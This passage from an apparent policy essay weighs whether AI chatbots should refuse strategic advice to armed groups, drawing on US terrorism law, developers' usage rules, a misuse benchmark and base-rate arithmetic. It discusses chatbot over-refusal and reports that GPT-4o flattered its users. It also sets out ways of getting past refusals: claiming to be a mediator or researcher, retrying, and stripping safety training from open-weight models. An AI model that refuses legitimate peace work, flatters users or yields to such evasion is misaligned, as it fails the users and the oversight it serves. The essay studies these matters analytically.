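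A victory for OpenAI in Florida would be of limited use to the industry. The prosecutor there has to prove a guilty state of mind about a shooting, but a conviction under section 2339B doesn't require knowledge of any planned violence.

### How platforms reacted to the same law

Fear of the law can change what companies do even if nobody is prosecuted. Douek's clearest example is Zoom, which in 2020 cancelled several events with Leila Khaled, an activist associated with a designated Palestinian group. Zoom's representatives later admitted that the law was unclear and that only a very aggressive reading would have made the company liable, but they had not thought the risk worth taking. Facebook and YouTube also removed a livestream with Khaled but cited their own rules, so outsiders could not tell whether the law had influenced them too.

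Rumble and Truth Social, which advertise themselves as havens of free speech, also ban material from designated groups. Truth Social tells users that the law requires this. Larger platforms often use blacklists that closely follow the American list. Many also prohibit independent praise of a listed group, which the 2010 ruling left lawful.

Platforms have removed a great deal of lawful speech under these policies. YouTube's software deleted hundreds of thousands of videos documenting human rights abuses in places such as Syria. In 2021 Facebook removed references to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem because its systems confused the mosque with a designated group. These errors show that moderation was crude, but they don't show that platforms made them out of fear of prosecution. Douek acknowledges that platforms have other reasons to remove this material, including political pressure and users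 who don't want to see violence.

A review commissioned by Meta found unintentional bias affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, and attributed it at least partly to Meta's interpretation of the material support law. Meta declined to publish that interpretation.

### Will AI companies be as cautious?

AI companies have a similar incentive to refuse. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask a chatbot how to negotiate with designated groups, and each pays $20 for the service. If the company refuses and they all cancel, it loses $20,000 a month. If answering carried a one in 10,000 chance each month of a penalty as large as Lafarge's, the expected cost would be about $78,000 a month. Refusing would be cheaper even if almost all of these people were mediators, students or villagers, whom the law generally lets a company advise. The real chance may be far smaller, but a company's lawyers can't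 easily estimate it.

So far there is little sign of refusals on this scale. In June 2025, four months after the first cartel designations, all six chatbots tested by the Institute for Integrated Transitions advised a priest on approaching a cartel in Michoacán. Boko Haram's AI units often got answers too. But the priest asked as a civilian, and the units had learned to get around refusals. A commander who openly names his group might get a very different response.

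AI companies have less reason than platforms to fear advertisers or other users, because most chats are private. A modern language model can also distinguish a mosque from a militia, which Facebook's systems failed to do. But platforms could argue that they had only carried other people's words. AI companies may not have that defence, so they have more reason to worry about legal liability.

A user whom a chatbot wrongly refuses to help would have little chance of winning a free-speech case, because the First Amendment restricts the government and no official ordered the refusal. But outsiders can detect excessive caution more easily in chatbots than on social media. A researcher can ask a chatbot the same question about a listed and an unlisted group many times and compare the answers.

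Douek argues that neither platforms nor the government gain much by clarifying the law. Companies would rather not spell out their obligations, and officials can make companies more cautious with a vague threat than with a precise rule. An AI company could ask the Secretary of State to approve advice to a group in peace talks, but that power does not extend to services in general, so approval might cover the advice but not the account the group uses to get it.

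## Whether AI systems should refuse

American law gives an AI company good reason to refuse a commander who says he belongs to a designated group, but it leaves most other questions about armed groups to the company's own rules. Companies wrote those rules mainly with bombs, massacres and propaganda in mind, so the rules are poorly suited to a question about how to keep allies together before peace talks.

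### What the developers' rules cover

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed rules, including usage policies that tell customers what they may do and a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) prohibits content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence", and neither users nor business customers can override this. Models may still discuss such agendas factually. If someone asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to Islamic State, the model should decline to write it but can explain how such pamphlets work and how families can counter them.

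The clause fits Islamic State better than M23 or a street gang, whose aims few people would call extremist. It is also unclear whether advice on a ceasefire aids a group's agenda or only the group. Another clause requires models to refuse users who reveal an illegal purpose, even if the model would have given the same information to someone else. Read literally, that clause would rule out nearly all help to an admitted rebel, since rebellion is illegal almost everywhere. A narrower reading would rule out help with an ambush but allow help with a prisoner exchange.

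The 2025 Spec also lets models translate or correct text a user supplies, even on sensitive subjects, as long as they add nothing dangerous. So a model could probably translate a commander's letter to a mediator, which might help the commander more than a page of general advice.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation, which requires a model to stay within fixed safety limits and think ahead about what its actions could lead to, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Thinking ahead matters more for strategic advice, because the harm usually depends on what the commander does afterwards.

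In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, which forbid facilitating terrorism, war crimes and persecution, have not changed. The older clauses are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The commander's question is one of those difficult cases.

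Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, bans using its products to facilitate or promote terrorism and violent extremism, or to support organisations associated with them. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates violent extremism or terrorism, but allows exceptions for education or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A mediator could reasonably argue that her work qualifies for an exception, but a chatbot has no procedure for assessing that argument.

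In *AI-Age Terrorist Financing*, Blazakis (2026) compares the three companies' public policies on terrorism and illicit finance, and warns that language models could make fraud, persuasion and coordination easier. Persuasion and coordination are close to strategic advice, but none of the three companies appears to have published a rule on giving such advice to armed groups. Their rules on politics mostly concern elections and propaganda. In practice, the model has to decide whether helping an armed group with a coalition counts as helping terrorism.

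### What models refuse in practice

Models don't always follow their developers' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited. Flattery would be a serious fault in an adviser to a commander thinking of rejecting a peace offer.

On 1 July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced what the organisation calls the first benchmark built specifically to test for terrorist and extremist misuse. The benchmark tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts, each a single question with no follow-up. About a third of the replies gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused outright in 57% of replies, and in another 15% they began by refusing but then supplied the content.

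The models refused about 80% of requests on explosives, but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring guns. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests on operational security and certain kinds of planning. Hadley suspects developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, but the rankings are rough. Hadley reports nearly 2,500 replies, or about 90 per model. The testers worded each request in three ways, so each model received only about 30 different requests. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, so the averages are weak evidence about the commercial chatbots that most people use.

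The benchmark does not appear to test strategic advice. Every category the organisation names in its results concerns weapons, attacks, or the planning and secrecy around them, and none concerns negotiation, alliances, hostages or ceasefires. The testers covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list, so a later version may include some political ones. Political requests look more innocent than requests for attack planning, so models would probably refuse them less often. For many of these requests, a low refusal rate would be a good result.

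The benchmark also can't measure how often models refuse legitimate requests. Every request in it was harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) argue in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* that safety work should better reflect how people use AI in practice. For strategic advice, this would mean testing questions from mediators and villagers as well as from commanders.

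### Fifty fighters among ten thousand users

Suppose 10,000 legitimate users and 50 members of armed groups ask a chatbot about dealing with armed groups in one month. The system flags 80% of the armed-group members and 5% of the legitimate users, and refuses everyone it flags.

| | Users | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| Members of armed groups | 50 | 40 | 10 |

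The system correctly refuses 40 members of armed groups and wrongly refuses 500 other people, so about 7% of the people it refuses belong to an armed group (40 ÷ 540). Better detection would hardly change this, since a system that caught all 50 members would still wrongly refuse 500 people. For half of its refusals to be correct, the system would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to 0.4%.

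These numbers are invented, and no developer seems to have published the real ones. But members of armed groups are surely a small minority of the people who ask about these groups, so most of the people that even a fairly accurate system refuses will be innocent.

Here the system refuses 12.5 legitimate users for each armed-group user it stops, which is worthwhile if stopping that user prevents more than 12.5 times the harm of one wrongful refusal. Refusing to give bomb-making instructions would easily pass this test. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the best response for all of them. Under the constitution, some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are safe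 enough to answer even if most senders mean harm.

Strategic advice would often fail the test. In the earlier example of a militia that wanted its prisoners back, a chatbot raised the militia's chance of success by one percentage point over books and human advisers. If the 40 people the system stopped came from 40 such militias, refusing them would prevent 0.4 successes on average. If ten of the 500 wrongly refused users were from ten different villages, each trying to get a roadblock removed, and good advice would have raised each village's chance from 20% to 30%, refusing those ten alone would prevent one success on average. The comparison would come out differently if the militias were trying to capture towns, or if the advice helped them much more.

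### Five ways to handle the commander's question

A developer can design a system to refuse by topic, by recipient or by request. The system can also give a graded response, or ask about the user's identity and goals before it answers. The table applies each design to the question "How do we keep our allies from leaving before the talks?"

| Design | Commander who names his group | Commander posing as a mediator | Mediator | Village elder |
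|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse by topic | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Refuse by recipient | No answer, if his group is on the list | Full answer | Full answer, unless the system takes her for a member | Full answer, unless the system takes him for a member |
| Refuse by request | Full answer, until he asks for threats or violence | The same | Full answer | Full answer |
| Graded response | Advice without penalties for leaving | The same | The same, unless context shows it is safe to add more | The same, unless context shows it is safe to add more |
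| Ask first | Depends on what he admits | Full answer, if his story is consistent | Full answer after a delay | Full answer, after he has put sensitive details in writing |

Refusing by topic works best when few honest people need the answer. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI is limiting how ChatGPT reconstructs past mass attacks, including the attackers' weapons and how they got them. The limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, so they will inconvenience some historians and journalists. A ban on questions about bargaining with armed groups would do far more damage, because most people asking would have a good reason.

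Topic filters can also block harmless questions. *Whose Safety?* (Isackson, 2026) describes how Gemini refused one, asked in French, about a Russian journalist's remarks on unrest in Paris after a match. This is only one anecdote, but a question from a teacher in Darfur would contain many more words that might trigger a filter.

Refusing based on who would receive the advice follows the law most closely and is easy to explain. But a commander can avoid refusal by leaving out his group's name, while a mediator or villager usually has to name the group to ask about it. A crude version that reacted to names might therefore refuse mediators and villagers more often than commanders. This approach would also do nothing about the many dangerous groups that no government has listed.

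Refusing specific requests avoids both problems. The system would answer the opening question for all three people, but refuse the commander if he then asked how to frighten a wavering partner. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar approach to violence in general. The company trains ChatGPT to recognise when people are discussing news, history, politics or fiction, and to draw a line when a conversation starts moving towards threats. To decide which requests to refuse, a developer could use the criteria for telling peace from coercion, especially whether the advice relies on violence and who would bear the harm.

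This design depends on what users reveal. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who just asks, but must refuse if the person says they are going to build one. That person could have got the answer by not mentioning the plan. In Tech Against Terrorism's test, the models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. For weapons, this is a failure, because the instructions are equally dangerous either way. The effect of strategic advice, however, does depend on what the user wants, so a model should pay some attention to stated purposes without assuming that they are true.

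A graded response would give the commander general advice about fears, shared demands and dividing posts, but leave out penalties for allies who leave. It could also add things he didn't ask for, such as outside monitors for a ceasefire or a warning about reprisals against civilians. An honest user whom the system misjudges would still get most of the answer. But the general advice also strengthens the commander's coalition, and the model must withhold the dangerous part, which the benchmark suggests many models fail to do.

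Asking questions before giving advice would bring the system closer to what a careful mediator does, and chatbots have scored very poorly at this in IFIT's tests. OpenAI's 2025 Spec forbids asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. A person who plans to build a bomb will deny it, and an innocent person may feel accused. But a model can ask who will attend the talks and what each ally fears, because it needs the answers to give good advice. These questions help honest users, and a commander who answers them frankly reveals more about himself.

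Suppose the system in the earlier example questions all 540 people it has flagged, and the answers clear 70% of the legitimate users but also half of the armed-group members. Wrongful refusals would fall from 500 to 150, but the system would stop only 20 members of armed groups instead of 40. Wrongful refusals for each member stopped would fall from 12.5 to 7.5. These figures don't include the risk that questions create for legitimate users. If the village elder explains who he is and which commander he is dealing with, the explanation stays on his phone, where a fighter at a checkpoint may find it.

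A developer can combine designs. For strategic advice, the best combination is probably to answer the general question, ask for whatever details the advice needs, and refuse particular requests for threats or violence. The system could also refuse to advise users who say they belong to designated groups, where the law is strictest.

### Account monitoring and verified mediators

Any of these designs can miss a pattern that appears only across many conversations. A question about alliances is innocuous on its own, but the same account might also have asked how to hide weapons from inspectors. OpenAI already uses a user's history in some cases. Bot Mutiny reports that ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence. ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such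 chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). People who break or circumvent the rules may lose access under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November.

These measures seem better suited to a lone attacker than to a commander, who may write about violence calmly. A mediator who asks about the same militia every day for six months would also have a history that looks suspicious. Human reviewers could often tell the mediator from the commander, but they would have to read confidential conversations.

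A policy of reporting users to the police is even harder to apply to armed groups. If someone in Ohio is planning a shooting, it is clear whom to call. In a civil war, the local police may belong to one side, and a villager reported for talking to rebels could be killed. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for that figure. OpenAI plans to begin publishing reports in early 2027.

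Verified access would let a developer identify some legitimate users in advance. Mediation organisations would apply, prove who they are, and receive fuller answers and fewer refusals. There are precedents in other fields. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a life-sciences model for approved organisations and their authorised users, and a classifier for child abuse images that requires an application and verification. No developer appears to offer mediators anything similar.

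The United Nations would pass such a check, but the teacher in Darfur might have no organisation to vouch for her. In the base-rate example, if 2,000 of the 10,000 legitimate users were verified and never refused, wrongful refusals would fall only from 500 to 400. Those 400 would be the people with the fewest other sources of advice. Established organisations could sponsor local partners, but the developer would then hold a list of people in contact with armed groups, which both sides in a war might try to steal. A verified mediator could also pass the answers to a commander, perhaps as part of her job.

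### Arguments for refusing

A developer has more reason for caution than a human adviser because a chatbot works at a much larger scale. A person can advise one or two armed groups at a time, and may resign if a group commits a massacre. A single chatbot could advise all of the roughly 380 groups that the ICRC counted, and any bias it had towards escalation would affect every conversation. But it can also advise governments, mediators and civilians, so scale multiplies the benefits as well as the harm. Scale is therefore a strong reason to refuse only if the advice does more harm than good.

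The Supreme Court's argument that outside help makes a group look legitimate might also apply to AI. It would be persuasive if a company announced a partnership with a rebel movement. It is less persuasive for a private conversation with a chatbot, because anyone can have one and it gives the group nothing to show its followers. A group might still gain respectability from a well-written statement, which is a good reason to refuse to help it deny a massacre but a poor reason to refuse to discuss a prisoner exchange.

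Legal risk supports refusing people who say they belong to designated groups, because a company that knowingly served them could face prosecution or sanctions. It gives much less reason to refuse everyone who mentions such a group, since the law generally permits a company to advise mediators and civilians. The danger is that company lawyers will prefer a broad rule, as social media platforms often have, because refusing too much doesn't expose a company to prosecution.

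The argument from complicity does not depend on consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons. Someone offers him a job developing them and tells him that if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought George could have good reason to refuse even though the work would still go ahead, because a person is specially responsible for what he himself does. An AI developer might likewise refuse to let its system advise people who kill civilians, even if they could use another chatbot.

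This argument is serious, and showing that uplift is low doesn't rebut it. But its force depends on what the help is for. An adviser who tells kidnappers how to hand captives safely to the Red Cross isn't an accomplice to kidnapping in any ordinary sense. A developer whose system refuses to help may also bear some blame if it turns away the captives' families as well.

### Arguments against refusing

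The main harm of refusal is that it can prevent peace work. An armed group that gets no help with a ceasefire may go on fighting, and a community that gets no help with its request to the local commander may go on living among mines. Supporters of refusal can reply that nobody has shown how much peace work AI makes possible. IFIT found that chatbots' advice on these problems was mediocre, although it is improving. All six chatbots in its 2025 test answered the priest who wanted to approach a cartel, so current rules may not be blocking much of this work. The possible loss of peace work is therefore strongest as an argument against making the rules much stricter, especially by refusing whole topics.

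Open-weight models limit what any refusal can achieve. Tech Against Terrorism tested two open-weight models after other people had removed their safety training. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. Hadley reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and the developer can't recall the copies.

But these models are not always good substitutes for commercial chatbots. Removing a model's safeguards can make its answers worse, and the largest open-weight models are too big to run on most personal computers. A small model may bargain badly, as the weakest models did in Liang and Xu's experiment. Boko Haram's units paid for commercial services despite meeting some refusals, so they presumably found the services useful anyway.

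In the militia example, the group had a 0.33 chance of success with a commercial chatbot and 0.32 with books and human advisers, so refusal would reduce its chance by 0.01. If a downloaded model gave it a chance of 0.327, refusal would reduce its chance by only 0.003. Hadley warns that somebody could also offer a powerful model without safeguards as an online service from a permissive country, in which case refusal would achieve even less. He argues that before releasing a model, developers should test whether others can remove its safeguards, and that companies hosting open-weight models should check their customers, but he doesn't want to ban these models.

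Lying about one's identity is even easier than running a private model. A commander can claim to be a mediator and try again if the system refuses. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, he has a 49% chance of getting at least one answer in three attempts (1 − 0.8³). Honest users are less likely to expect a refusal and may give up after the first one.

Even so, many people don't hide what they are doing. Users running a Chinese influence operation, later exposed by OpenAI, uploaded internal reports that described their objectives. A commander who wants specific advice must also describe his situation, and it is harder to keep up a false story over weeks than in one message. AI systems can therefore refuse careless users and slow careful ones. Refusing is more useful for preventing attacks, where a delay may give the police time to act, than for withholding strategic advice,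 which a group may need only once.

A final objection is that refusal favours states. Governments decide which groups to list as terrorist, and their officials can ask a chatbot about negotiations without naming a listed group. A system that refused rebels would have helped Habyarimana's government while it was obstructing the Arusha Accords. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants more people to be able to use and shape AI, rather than have a few people control its benefits. Refusing one side of a war while advising the other is hard to reconcile with that aim.

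Many governments face elections, courts and treaties, while most militias don't, which is a reason to trust some governments more than some rebels. That doesn't help much in Sudan, where a military government is fighting a paramilitary force it once employed. A developer could instead refuse to help anyone, government or rebel, threaten civilians or plan a false ceasefire. OpenAI's red lines already cover war crimes, genocide and persecution, which both armies and rebels commit. Even a rule that applied to everyone would restrict rebels more in practice, because a government can hire its own experts or pay for its own model.
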